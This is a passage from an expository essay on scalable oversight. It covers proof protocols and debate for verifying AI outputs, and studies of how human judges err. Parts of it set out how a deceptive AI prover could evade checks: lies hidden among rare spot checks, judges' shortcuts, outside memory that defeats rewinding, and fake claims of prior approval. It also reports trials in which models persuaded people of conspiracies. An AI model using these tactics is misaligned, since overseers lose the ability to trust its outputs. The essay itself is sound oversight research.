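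The levels give the prover a chance to cheat. A proximity proof shows only that some list close to the true first-level answers leads to the second-level questions. There may be many such lists, and the prover could pick whichever suits it during the conversation. Chen and colleagues prevent this by making the prover send a checksum of every level at the start. The checksum is long enough that at most one list near the true one matches it.

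### Which tasks are robust

The restriction excludes some of the tasks that motivate the work. Chen and colleagues begin with a long legal contract in which every passage has to be correct. If one bad passage in 100 changes the verdict, the computation is not robust.

They suggest that redundancy could make many natural tasks robust, for example by rephrasing a question or by asking several people and taking the majority. This works well against independent errors but poorly against a lying prover. Suppose 25 people judge each of the 100 passages. The prover can hide one bad passage by misreporting only 13 of the 2,500 judgements. To have a 99% chance of finding at least one of the 13, a verifier has to check about 750 judgements, or 30% of the total. That percentage is the same for a contract of any length, so the number of human judgements needed still grows in proportion to the contract's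 length.

Computations that weigh many pieces of evidence are better candidates, but their robustness still depends on the input. A majority vote is robust when 700 of 1,000 people agree and fragile when only 501 do. Chen and colleagues require robustness on every input, which a plain majority vote can't satisfy, while Guan and colleagues require it only on the actual input. Both soundness theorems assume robustness, and the verifier doesn't check it. If people would split 499 to 501 and the prover reports 501 to 499, two lies reverse the result, and a few dozen spot checks will almost certainly miss them.

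Chen and colleagues list the question of which realistic oversight tasks are robust as future work.

### Rewinding the prover

A developer can save an AI model's state, ask it a question, then restore the saved state and ask something else, and the model will have no memory of the first question. Guan and colleagues use this ability to build a proof system. The prover works out its full list of answers, and the verifier then saves a snapshot of the prover's state. For each entry it reads, the verifier restores the snapshot and asks for that entry alone, so the prover can't adapt one reply to the other questions.

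Rewinding replaces the fingerprint and needs no cryptography. Guan and colleagues see this as an advantage, partly because AI is increasing scrutiny of the unproven assumptions behind cryptography. They cite proposed refutations of the exponential time hypothesis that AI systems produced in October 2026. The hypothesis is a standard conjecture about how hard certain search problems are.

A single run uses about $1.8/\varepsilon$ spot checks and accepts a false output with probability at most 1/3. The chance of missing lies contributes 1/6 to this bound, and the algebra that links the list to the output contributes the other 1/6. Repeating the run from a fresh snapshot lowers the error. The honest prover's work is proportional to the size of the original computation, whereas Chen and colleagues guarantee only that it is polynomial.

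In return, the guarantee covers only cheating provers whose entire memory the verifier can restore from a snapshot. Guan and colleagues stress that storage outside the snapshot breaks the guarantee. An AI agent that can write to a file between questions, or leave a message for another copy of itself, could keep track of what the verifier has already asked.

The protocol was tested on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The oracle was a small image classifier that sees six pixels of a digit and names it correctly 59.4% of the time. The computation ran the classifier on many random six-pixel views of one image and checked whether most of the votes were for a given digit. The number of views ranged from 256 to $2^{26}$, or about 67 million. At every size, the verifier needed a median of 74 to 80 queries, typically 76, because the median robustness stayed between 0.30 and 0.32. At the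 largest size, the computation itself makes 840,000 times as many queries as the verifier. The verifier's query count was set by a very strict target, an error below one in a trillion. At the same robustness, 13 queries would keep the chance of missing every lie below 1%.

The experiment shows that the protocol runs and that its query count doesn't grow with the computation. It provides less evidence about oversight. Guan and colleagues chose 50 images for which the vote was reasonably clear. They also point out that the verifier could have estimated the majority without a prover by sampling about as many views. The prover becomes useful when a computation processes the answers further or uses them to choose later questions, and theirs did neither. On the largest computations, the prover took about 60 times as long as direct evaluation.

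### One budget for errors and lies

The six-pixel classifier misreads four views in ten, but this does not affect the theorem, which assumes the oracle's answers are true. Chen and colleagues make the same assumption about human judgement. When people check facts, some of their answers are false, and these errors count against the same tolerance as the prover's lies.

This is easy to work out when the questions don't depend on earlier answers. Let $a$ be the list of true answers, $h$ the judge's answers and $w$ the prover's list, and let $\Delta$ be the share of positions in which two lists differ. Suppose the judge makes repeatable errors on a share $\beta$ of the questions, so $\Delta(a,h)=\beta$. If the prover's output is false, robustness gives $\Delta(a,w) > \varepsilon$, and therefore

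$$\Delta(h,w) \ge \Delta(a,w) - \Delta(a,h) > \varepsilon - \beta.$$

The spot checks compare $w$ with $h$, so the judge contradicts the prover on a share of questions that may be barely above $\varepsilon-\beta$. The number of checks grows accordingly. For a computation with $\varepsilon = 10\%$ and a 1% chance of missing a false output:

| Judge's error rate | Share of the prover's list that the judge contradicts | Spot checks needed |
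|---|---|---|
| 0% | over 10% | 44 |
| 5% | over 5% | 90 |
| 8% | over 2% | 228 |
| 9% | over 1% | 459 |
| 10% or more | possibly none | no number is enough |

In the last row, the judge's own mistakes may be enough to produce a false output. The prover can then copy the judge's answers exactly and pass every check.

These figures assume that a single contradiction leads to rejection. A prover that reported the truth would therefore pass 90 checks by a judge with a 5% error rate only about 1% of the time. To pass reliably, an honest prover must instead report what the judge would say, including the judge's mistakes. The output will still be correct as long as $\beta$ is at most $\varepsilon$.

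To elicit truthful reports, a verifier has to allow some contradictions between the prover and the judge. A truthful prover disagrees with the judge on a share $\beta$ of the questions and a cheating one on more than $\varepsilon-\beta$, so the verifier can tell them apart only if $\beta < \varepsilon/2$. With $\varepsilon = 10\%$ and $\beta = 2\%$, a verifier could make 150 checks and allow up to six contradictions. It would then reject a truthful prover about 3% of the time and accept a false output at most 4% of the time.

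Here $\beta$ is the judge's error rate on the questions in this computation, which may be much higher than on questions in general. If later questions depend on earlier answers, the prover can influence $\beta$. One lie near the start may send the computation towards questions that people usually get wrong, and those errors require no further lies from the prover. The bound on $\beta$ then has to hold on every path the prover could reach by telling a few lies.

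Spot checks protect the judge from some persuasion. The questions come from the computation, and the prover supplies only its predicted answers and cannot argue for them. It can influence the judge only through the material under review. For example, if an AI drafted the contract, it chose the wording of each passage that people read.

### Debate with a limit on fragility

In Li and colleagues' debate about published papers, Bob can win by showing that Alice's argument is too fragile. They measure fragility with fractional block sensitivity, a quantity from the study of how many questions an algorithm must ask.

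Suppose Alice supports a claim with $q$ subclaims and states whether each is true. Call a set of her answers sensitive if reversing all of them together would reverse her conclusion. Bob gives each answer $i$ a weight $t_i \ge 0$ so that the weights in every sensitive set add up to at least 1. The fractional block sensitivity $\rho$ is the smallest total weight that achieves this:

$$\rho = \min\Big\{\sum_i t_i \;:\; \sum_{i \in B} t_i \ge 1 \text{ for every sensitive set } B\Big\}.$$

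If Alice's conclusion is false, the set of her false answers is sensitive, because correcting them would reverse the conclusion. Bob doesn't know which answers are false, but their weights add up to at least 1 out of a total of $\rho$. If he picks answer $i$ with probability $t_i/\rho$, he picks a false one with probability at least $1/\rho$.

For a debate over 99 papers, the values are as follows.

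| What Alice says | False answers needed to reverse it | $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|
| 66 papers support the claim, and a majority is enough | 17 | 3.9 |
| 60 papers support it, and a majority is enough | 11 | 5.5 |
| 50 papers support it, and a majority is enough | 1 | 50 |
| All 99 support it, and the claim needs all of them | 1 | 99 |

Bob can also use the weights to choose which papers to check. In the first row, checking a random paper out of all 99 exposes a lie 17% of the time. Picking from only the 66 that Alice counts in her favour raises this to 26%, since a lie about the other 33 would not have helped her. Li and colleagues note that an $\varepsilon$-robust computation has $\rho$ of order $1/\varepsilon$, and that uniform spot checks are a special case of this kind of sampling.

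The players fix a limit on $\rho$ in advance, and Alice loses at once if she exceeds it. Bob can therefore check robustness from Alice's own answers instead of assuming it. The limit also prevents Alice from winning with some true claims. If exactly 50 of 99 papers support a claim, an honest Alice has to find another argument for it.

Each subclaim may need its own argument, so the debate can continue for $d$ levels before a person judges a single final question. If the claim at one level is false, the subclaim debated at the next level is also false with probability at least $1/\rho$, so one debate catches Alice with probability at least $\rho^{-d}$. Catching her reliably takes on the order of $\rho^d$ debates. With $\rho = 4$ and three levels of 99 subclaims each, one debate catches her with probability at least 1/64, and 293 debates are enough to catch her with 99% probability. Checking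 every final question would take 970,299 judgements. With $\rho = 50$, the minimum chance of catching her in one debate falls to 1 in 125,000.

Bob only needs to know how much the conclusion depends on each subclaim, so he can follow this strategy even when the false subclaim would be too hard for him to find. Honest play is also the best strategy for both sides on every individual question, whatever the opponent does.

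The judge's errors also reduce the share of wrong answers this protocol can tolerate, and that share shrinks with depth. Let $\eta$ be the probability that a debate ends on a question that the judge gets wrong. Bob reaches a false final answer with probability at least $\rho^{-d}$. In the worst case, the judge's errors fall on exactly those answers, so the guaranteed chance of catching Alice drops to $\rho^{-d} - \eta$. With $\rho = 4$, the guarantee disappears once $\eta$ reaches 1.6% for three levels or 0.1% for five. Alice chooses the subclaims, so she can search for an argument that raises $\eta$. If the argument has many levels, a protocol that is safe with a perfect judge may fail with one who is right 99% of the time.

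### The lower bound and prover-estimator debate

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol of this type can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box. The result holds even when the verifier has advantages such as an honest Bob and sight of the whole tree of subclaims. If every step in the tree has sensitivity at least $\rho$ and the final questions are all different, a verifier that is right with probability $1-\gamma$ still needs at least $(1-2\gamma)\rho^d$ queries. With $\rho = 4$, three levels ($d = 3$) and 90% reliability, it needs at least 52 queries.

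The proof generalises the example of the 10,000 questions. However the verifier spreads its queries, some sensitive set of answers receives at most a share $\rho^{-d}$ of them. Changing the answers in that set reverses whether the claim is true, but the verifier rarely queries them.

The bound counts Bob's queries as well as the judge's, so it doesn't contradict the earlier protocols in which a person answers only one question. In those protocols, Bob does a great deal of work to find the right question. Li and colleagues conclude that further progress requires looking inside the black box. They doubt that the classical methods can do this for people, because that would require reading the code that implements human judgement.

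The same limit applies to prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed to stop Alice from hiding a flaw where Bob can't find it. Alice splits a claim into subclaims, and Bob only estimates how likely each is to be true. Alice then chooses an estimate and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. If neither can find a flaw, Bob wins.

Bob could defeat a correct argument by giving many of its subclaims slightly low probabilities. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require stability, meaning that small changes in the subclaims' probabilities must not change the conclusion much. An early version of the paper defined stability using conditional probabilities, which led to an error in the main theorem. The corrected version uses the overall probability of each subclaim. Li and colleagues show that this condition is equivalent to a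 bound on fractional block sensitivity.

Stability affects whether an honest Alice can win, but soundness doesn't require it, since an honest Bob beats false arguments on average even when they are unstable. The guarantees of Li and colleagues are stronger in one respect, because they hold for each question separately. In prover-estimator debate, Bob's winning strategy works only on average over the questions, and it may depend on Alice's strategy.

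### Letting the critic overturn the judge

In all these protocols, the judge's answer is final. In a 2025 post, *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving proposes letting Bob overturn some of the judge's answers. He assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of questions drawn from some distribution $\mu$, and that nobody knows in advance which ones.

Bob chooses a rule $R$ that marks at most a share $\varepsilon$ of questions drawn from $\mu$. Whenever the judge receives a marked question during the debate, Bob may replace the judge's answer with any other.

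If Alice's claim is false, an honest Bob can mark exactly the questions the judge gets wrong and correct the answers, so the debate proceeds as if the judge were perfect. If her claim is true, a dishonest Bob can use his allowance to replace correct answers with false ones. Irving concludes that, when both players have unlimited computing power, Alice can win if and only if she has an argument that still holds despite errors on a share $\varepsilon$ of the questions.

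This partly resolves the 2023 open problem about a judge who errs on an unknown subset of questions. The judge's errors no longer threaten soundness, but they make true claims harder to prove. The judge and a dishonest Bob can also err on different questions, so to be safe against both, an argument has to withstand wrong answers to up to a $2\varepsilon$ share of questions.

Bob's rule has to cover every possible question, so he can't write it down. In Irving's solution, which resembles rewinding, the developers take a snapshot of Bob, called Cliff, and ask him whether to reject each question, resetting him every time. They also draw random questions from $\mu$ to confirm that Cliff doesn't reject too many, which takes no human judgements. But Cliff must have thought through all his objections before the debate begins. Irving suggests building Cliff up gradually as the debate proceeds, but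 doesn't know how to do this when different branches ask overlapping questions. He is also unsure how much of the result holds when the players have limited computing power.

### Which questions the error rate refers to

Irving calls his own protocol misleading as stated, because it doesn't specify the question distribution $\mu$. This could be either the natural distribution of questions that people normally receive or the induced distribution of questions that trained debaters end up putting to the judge.

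The choice matters because trained debaters may mostly ask the judge strange questions, drawn from the 1% of natural questions that people get wrong. If Bob is allowed to overturn the answers to only 1% of the questions actually asked, he can correct only a small fraction of the mistakes.

If his allowance also refers to natural questions, he can reject the whole strange region and the protocol stays sound, but Alice can't rely on any answer from that region, even a correct one. Using the induced distribution for both would let her argue about unusual subjects, provided that people are right about nearly all of the strange questions, which nobody has shown.

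Wei Dai, in a comment on the post, asked how anyone could confirm a value of $\varepsilon$ by experiment when many of the questions have no known answer. As one option, Irving suggested that developers spend more to get better answers to some questions, for example from teams with more expertise and time, and use those answers to estimate how often ordinary answers are wrong. This requires knowing $\mu$, which Irving concedes is hard, and it misses any mistake that the expert team shares.

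Irving's second option is for developers to raise $\varepsilon$ until the AI stops making progress on the task, then lower it slightly. He says this "isn't amazing" but expects to need it for many safety settings. The resulting value is the largest error rate that developers can guard against while keeping the system useful. If people make more errors than that, the guarantee doesn't apply.

Dai also objected that tolerating wrong answers could limit what Alice can prove. He imagined replacing the judge with an oracle that correctly answers whether any given computer program will eventually stop, and debating whether one particular program does. The oracle can answer that question directly, but the answers that bear on this program are such a tiny fraction of all possible answers that Bob can reject them all within his allowance. Alice then wins only if she could have proved the claim without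 the oracle.

The same could happen with human judges. If questions about a rare disease make up less than 1% of what doctors normally hear, a 1% allowance on natural questions lets Bob overturn everything doctors say about it, so he could defeat any argument about the disease, however reliable the doctors are.

Dai asked whether Bob chooses his rule after seeing the debate question. In the version with Cliff he does, because the protocol takes the snapshot after posing the question. Irving replied about how to set $\varepsilon$ but did not address this example. Making Bob choose first would weaken the objection, because a dishonest Bob could no longer tailor his rule to the topic of the debate. An honest Bob wants to reject the same mistakes whatever the topic, but he would have to know all of them in advance, not just the ones that matter to the debate.

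Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, argued that human error needs a much more detailed model, because people make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or stressed, and a manipulator can push their mistakes in a chosen direction. In Irving's model, a debater who learns which phrasings mislead people changes the induced distribution, so an $\varepsilon$ measured with plain wording no longer applies to the questions the judge receives.

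## Experiments on how people err when they check arguments

Researchers in education, medicine and forensic science have measured how often judges err and whether that rate stays the same from one check to the next, mostly for reasons unrelated to AI. No theorem establishes either. The results bear on three assumptions in the theorems: the judge is equally reliable on every check, errors on repeated checks are independent, and a limit on the judge's errors holds whatever the prover does.

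### Mathematicians judging short proofs

Inglis and Alcock, in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, asked 12 research mathematicians and 18 first-year undergraduates to judge six short arguments, with no time limit. Three of the arguments contain clear mistakes. One assumes the conclusion it sets out to prove. Another proves a true theorem, that infinitely many primes leave remainder 1 when divided by 4, but relies on the false claim that every number with that remainder has a prime factor with the same remainder. (The number 21 is a counterexample, since its prime factors are 3 and 7.)

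| Argument | Mathematicians who accepted it (of 12) | Undergraduates who accepted it (of 18) |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed: muddled algebra about multiples of 3 | 0 | 9 |
| Flawed: assumes its conclusion | 0 | 11 |
| Flawed: false claim about prime factors | 0 | 8 |
| Contestable: awkward proof by contradiction | 7 | 11 |
| Contestable: leaves out a justification | 5 | 4 |
| Contestable: integral of $1/x$ as a limit | 6 | 11 |

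The undergraduates accepted the flawed arguments about half the time. 61% of them misjudged the argument that assumes its conclusion. If that is close to the share among all such students, a larger panel of them would be more likely than a smaller one to reach the wrong verdict.

All 12 mathematicians rejected every flawed argument, but the sample is so small that, at 95% confidence, up to 22% of similar mathematicians might accept any given one. These proofs were also only a few lines long.

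Both groups took about the same total time, but the undergraduates spent 55% of it looking at formulae, compared with 45% for the mathematicians. The mathematicians moved their eyes back and forth between neighbouring lines more often, which Inglis and Alcock interpret as a search for the unstated reason why one line follows from the last. If they are right, an inexperienced reader may be easier to mislead with fluent algebra, but the experiment did not test this because it did not vary the wording of any argument.

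### Disagreement that is not error

The mathematicians split almost evenly on the other three arguments. Weber had already used one of them in interviews with eight mathematicians, who thought aloud as they read (*How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?*, 2008). The argument is that if $n^2 = 3x$, then $n \cdot n = 3x$, and therefore 3 divides $n$. The last step is correct because 3 is prime, but that reason isn't in the argument.

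All eight noticed the gap and knew the theorem that fills it, but five rejected the proof and three accepted it. They agreed on the mathematics but disagreed about the standard, because they were unsure which theorems a student in that course could take for granted. None of the three kinds of error describes this disagreement, which belongs to the job in which the judge's opinion helps define the right answer. A protocol that treats one group's verdict as the truth would count the other group as unreliable.

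Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (*On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, 2013) found similar disagreement among 109 mathematicians about an argument in undergraduate calculus. Applied mathematicians accepted it more often than pure mathematicians did. Most who accepted it kept their verdict after reading an objection that other mathematicians had raised, so a debater who raised the same objection would have failed to persuade them.

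The disagreement seems limited to unusual or incomplete arguments. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians’ disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, had 94 mathematicians assess five arguments. They disagreed about a visual argument and a computer-assisted one, but there was strong consensus that the typical proofs were valid. Many also expected colleagues to disagree with them about the unusual cases. A developer could therefore ask judges to flag questions on which they expect disagreement, then settle the standard before measuring anyone's errors.

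### How experts check a single step

The eight mathematicians Weber interviewed judged 225 assertions in total. They accepted 122 at once without comment, rejected 20 and could not decide about six. They were unsure about the other 77 at first, but then accepted them for the following reasons.

| Reason for accepting the assertion | Number |
|---|---|
| Wrote or described a proof of it | 15 |
| Gave an informal argument | 33 |
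| Tried examples | 19 |
| Other reasons | 10 |

The participants proved only 15 of the 199 assertions they accepted. One of them had to check a claim about $3^a+1$ for every even number $a$. He worked out that $3^2+1=10$, saw that this fitted the claim and moved on.

Testing small numbers is efficient when the author is honest, and the claim about $3^a+1$ is true. But a prover who knows the habit can exploit it. The claim that $1141n^2+1$ is never a perfect square holds for every positive whole number $n$ up to about $10^{25}$ and then fails. A reviewer who tests small numbers will pass it on every reading, and so will a second reviewer who uses the same method. The error comes from a sensible shortcut that many experts share.

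Experts also consider who wrote a proof. Six of Weber's eight participants said they would read a colleague's proof differently from a student's. One said he would assume that a colleague's steps were correct and work hard to justify each one. *The role of authorial context in mathematicians’ evaluations of proof* reports interviews in which nine mathematicians judged identical arguments differently depending on whether they believed a student or a mathematician had written them.

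In a larger experiment, 190 research mathematicians rated how persuasive they found several arguments, from 0 to 100. Those who knew that the eminent mathematician J. E. Littlewood had written a visual argument rated it 17 points higher on average than those who read it unsigned. Naming the source made no detectable difference to the ratings of a short textbook proof by induction. Authority may therefore matter most when an argument leaves more for the reader to fill in.

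Reviewers have good reason to trust good mathematicians, who make fewer mistakes. But a prover can earn a reputation with true claims and then use it to get a false one accepted. A limit on reviewers' errors measured with unsigned arguments may not hold when they know an argument comes from an AI system that excels at mathematics.

### Planted errors in manuscripts

Peer review is a harder test than checking a six-line proof, because reviewers have to look for faults throughout a full paper. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) inserted nine major and five minor errors into each of three medical papers and sent the papers to 607 reviewers for the general medical journal BMJ. They randomly assigned the reviewers to face-to-face training, a self-taught course or no training. Between 418 and 522 reviewers examined each paper, according to *Keep calm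 and carry on*, a later commentary on peer review.

Reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, missing 71%. They found an average of 2.71 in the second paper and 3.0 in the third. Training had little effect. Cochrane, an organisation that compiles medical evidence, later reviewed ten studies and likewise concluded that training may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors.

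Adding reviewers helps less than the average number of errors each reviewer found suggests. If every error were equally easy to find, three randomly chosen reviewers would together find about 5.7 of the nine errors. When some errors are harder to find than others, the three are expected to find fewer, because they tend to find the same easy ones. Schroter and colleagues' reviewers found some errors much more often than others, most often a biased method of assigning patients to treatments.

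The spread of scores also shows that reviewers were not equally reliable. If every reviewer had the same chance of finding a given error, and found or missed each error independently, the standard deviation of the number found would be at most 1.36. *Keep calm and carry on* reports a standard deviation of 1.9, which makes the variance almost twice that maximum. Some reviewers found many errors and others hardly any, whether because of ability or effort. The average success rate therefore overstates how well a journal is protected when it draws a weak reviewer.

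Each reviewer read each paper only once, so the experiment cannot distinguish errors a reviewer missed by chance from errors that reviewer would miss every time. A dishonest prover would also try to hide errors where reviewers are least likely to look, which Schroter and colleagues did not try to do.

### When faults are rare

Every paper in that experiment was badly flawed. A person who checks the work of a good AI system sees mostly correct work, and experiments on visual search suggest that faults are harder to catch when they are rare.

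In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools among pictures of other objects, a task modelled on airport baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. When tools were rare, volunteers often gave up before they had time to find one.

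Fleck and Mitroff (2007) argued in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* that many of these misses were slips of the finger by people who had got used to pressing "no". When they let volunteers correct their previous answer, most of the effect disappeared. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) then showed in *Even in Correctable Search, Some Types of Rare Targets Are Frequently Missed* that the effect remains in harder searches even when people can correct their answers.

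Radiologists also miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later reviewed the same 100 cases in one session, where half had cancer, they missed 12%. The settings differed in other ways, since the second group knew they were in a study, but the result matches the laboratory findings.

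These experiments contradict the assumption of constant reliability. Reliability falls as faults become rarer, which is awkward for AI oversight. Suppose that a reviewer checks 10,000 AI outputs and misses faults at the rates that Wolfe and colleagues measured. If half of the outputs are faulty, the reviewer misses 350 of 5,000 faults, or 7%. If only 1% are faulty, the reviewer misses 30 of 100, or 30%. The smaller total is better if the faults are ordinary mistakes. But if the AI is deceptive and needs only one false claim to pass, the share missed matters more than the total, and the AI can raise that share by doing everything else correctly.

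A prover can therefore make the judge less reliable without any persuasive wording. The lower limit $c$ that Zhang and colleagues place on a reviewer's reliability has to hold even after hundreds of correct answers in a row. If $c$ is measured at 0.93 in a trial where half the items are faulty, but is really 0.70 when faults are rare, the bound on false acceptance for five of the small matrix checks described earlier rises from 4.4% to 11.6%. Reading a proof differs from searching an image, so the actual drop in $c$ could be larger or smaller.

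*Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists this as an open problem for people who audit AI systems. It notes that an auditor may see data that is nearly all fine, which makes it hard to stay attentive. A second paper by Wolfe and colleagues, *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007), offers a possible remedy. Several attempts to make people more willing to report a rare target failed, but short bursts of practice with frequent targets and full feedback worked, and the benefit lasted into the following period of rare targets. For AI oversight, this would mean regularly giving reviewers batches of work with known faults. The planted faults would have to resemble real ones, which is difficult if nobody knows what a deceptive system's faults look like.

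### Long sessions

In the 1940s Norman Mackworth tested how long people can watch for rare signals, a problem the British air force had noticed in radar operators. His volunteers watched a clock-like hand for two hours and reported when it made a double jump. *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948) reports that they missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half hour and about 26% in the second, and that their performance changed little after that.

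A much more famous result about tired decision-makers is less secure. *Extraneous Factors in Judicial Decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) analysed 1,112 parole rulings by eight Israeli judges over 50 days. The judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session, almost none by the end, and about 65% again after a meal break.

Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011) objected in *Overlooked Factors in the Analysis of Parole Decisions* that the order of cases was not random. The board tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and prisoners without a lawyer usually came last. These prisoners won parole 15% of the time, compared with 35% for those with a lawyer. Danziger and colleagues replied that the pattern remained after they accounted for legal representation.

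In *The Irrational Hungry Judge Effect Revisited*, Glöckner (2016) raised another difficulty. Favourable rulings took about 7.4 minutes on average, compared with 5.2 for unfavourable ones. If judges avoid starting a case that looks long just before a break, the last cases of a session will mostly be quick rejections. Glöckner's simulations showed that this avoidance alone could produce much of the decline in favourable rulings.

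Even if fatigue explained the whole pattern, the study would show only that the judges' leniency changed. It could not measure a verifier's error rate, because nobody knows which requests the judges should have granted. A tired parole judge who says no is choosing the safe default, but the easy default for someone reviewing AI output may be to approve, in which case fatigue would increase false acceptance.

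The largest trial of fatigue in a real checking task found no effect on detection. In English breast screening, two readers examine each mammogram. Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings of Screening Mammograms*, randomised batches of mammograms from nearly 1.2 million women to be read by both readers in the same order or in opposite orders. If readers get worse towards the end of a batch, opposite orders should catch more cancers, because one reader sees early the cases that the other sees late. The detection rates were 0.88% with opposite orders and 0.87% with the same order, a difference that chance easily explains.

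Half of these batches contained 35 cases or fewer, so the trial provides little evidence about a reviewer who works through AI output all day. The evidence overall suggests that reliability can fall during long, monotonous sessions but doesn't have to fall in short ones. A reviewer may have to lower $c$ over the course of a long session for the bounds of Zhang and colleagues to hold.

### A second look at the same item

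In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* (2012), Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues asked 72 examiners to repeat fingerprint comparisons they had made about seven months earlier.

Examiners who had wrongly decided that two prints from the same finger came from different people repeated the mistake 30% of the time. The opposite error, matching prints from different people, occurred only four times in the first round, and no examiner repeated it. *Accuracy and Reliability of Forensic Latent Fingerprint Decisions* (2011), an earlier study of 169 examiners by the same group, found a 7.5% rate of wrongly ruling out a match.

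The 30% recurrence rate suggests that these errors are a mixture of lapses and fixed misjudgements. If all were lapses, equally likely on every pair, about 7.5% would recur, and if all were fixed misjudgements, all would recur. Suppose an examiner compares each pair twice and errs only when both comparisons are wrong. If errors were independent, the second comparison would cut the error rate from 7.5% to about 0.6%. With 30% of errors recurring, it cuts the rate to about 2.3%, which is still a useful improvement but four times the rate under independence. Some pairs are hard for everyone, so a different examiner may not do much better.

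Seven months is also much longer than most reviewers wait before rereading something. When people reread something soon afterwards, they tend to anchor, staying too close to a figure or judgement they have already met, such as their own first verdict. In *Playing Dice with Criminal Sentences* (Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, 2006), legal professionals rolled a pair of dice before proposing a sentence for a shoplifter. The dice were loaded to total either 3 or 9. Those who rolled 3 proposed 5.3 months on average, and those who rolled 9 proposed 7.8 months, although they knew the number came from dice.

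Experts can change their earlier judgment when they learn of another person's verdict. Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006), in *Contextual Information Renders Experts Vulnerable to Making Erroneous Identifications*, gave each of five fingerprint experts a pair of prints that the expert had declared a match about five years before. They told each expert that the FBI had wrongly matched this pair after the 2004 Madrid train bombings. Three experts now said that the prints did not match, one said that there was too little information to decide, and one still called them a match. The sample is very small, but ordinary inconsistency is unlikely to explain four changes out of five, because the examiners in Ulery and colleagues' study repeated 89% of their matches without such a suggestion.

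Similar evidence about mathematicians is indirect. Inglis and Aberdein, in *Are aesthetic judgements purely aesthetic?*, found that mathematicians' aesthetic opinions of a proof tend to move towards those of others. This might not extend to validity, where there is usually more to check. However, Weber and Mejia-Ramos (2011), in *Why and how mathematicians read proofs*, identified three strategies for reading a proof, one of which is to rely on other mathematicians who have read it. If a second referee reads less closely because the first one approved, their two reports are weaker evidence than two independent checks.

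Repeated checks are therefore not independent, even when nobody is trying to deceive the reviewer. Organisers can partly restore independence by using different reviewers and hiding earlier verdicts from them. An AI prover could undo that precaution by writing "two previous reviewers have confirmed this step".

### How far conversational AI shifts beliefs

Several large trials in 2025 and 2026 measured how much conversations with AI systems change people's minds about politics and conspiracy theories. Participants stated their opinions and did not check proofs.

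In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 people debated a social or political issue with either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 received basic facts about its opponent, such as age, education and political leaning, the odds that the opponent agreed with it more after the debate were 81% higher than with a human debater. Without these facts, GPT-4 was not significantly more persuasive than people.

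In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), nearly 77,000 people in Britain each talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Training a model to persuade increased its effect by up to 51%, and changing its instructions by up to 27%. Adapting the arguments to the individual made much less difference. A system that combined the most effective methods moved people's opinions by about 16 points on a 100-point scale.

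The researchers also checked more than 466,000 factual claims the models made. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. For example, 78% of GPT-4o's claims were accurate under most instructions, but only 62% were accurate when it was told to persuade by giving as much information as possible, which also made it more persuasive.

This doesn't show that false claims persuade better than true ones. A model that puts more factual claims into each reply may persuade because there are more of them, and also make more mistakes. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues found a case in which the less accurate side persuaded less. Before the 2024 US presidential election, 2,306 Americans talked with a model that argued for one of the two main candidates. The model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely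 Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. The one arguing for Donald Trump made more inaccurate claims and moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, where the effects on opposing voters were about 10 points, the models that supported right-wing candidates were again less accurate.

A judge's feeling of being convinced by a detailed reply is poor evidence that the reply is correct, and training a prover to be convincing can succeed without making it more accurate. Both points hold whether inaccuracy causes persuasion or only accompanies it.

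These trials show that the prover's choice of message affects what people believe, so a judge's error rate measured with one style of argument may not hold for another. The trials do not give a value for $c$, because a 16-point shift in average opinion is not the same as a 16% chance of accepting a false proof. People also probably resist persuasion better when they can check a claim against a record or do the arithmetic. The models in these trials are older than those now available.

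Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing whether truth has an advantage over falsehood. In *Large Language Models Can Effectively Convince People to Believe Conspiracies*, 2,724 Americans each discussed with GPT-4o a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers instructed the model to argue for or against the theory. A version without safeguards raised belief about as much as it lowered it, and the ordinary version gave similar results. On these topics and with this model, lying was no harder than refuting a lie, contrary to the empirical claim on which Irving and colleagues based debate.

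Two further results are more favourable to debate. A follow-up conversation in which the AI corrected the false claims reversed the beliefs that the first conversation had created, which suggests that people can recognise a rebuttal once they hear it. However, participants heard the two sides one after the other, and the model correcting the claims had no opponent to answer back. Instructing GPT-4o to use only accurate information also made it much less able to promote conspiracy theories. That restriction gives truth an advantage only if the prover obeys it or someone else checks its claims.

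## Experiments in which people judge AI debaters and advisers

Experiments on AI oversight put people in a role closer to a proof verifier's than the persuasion trials do. A judge reads a debate between two AI systems or questions a single AI adviser (a setup called consultancy), then chooses between two answers to a factual question, one right and one wrong.

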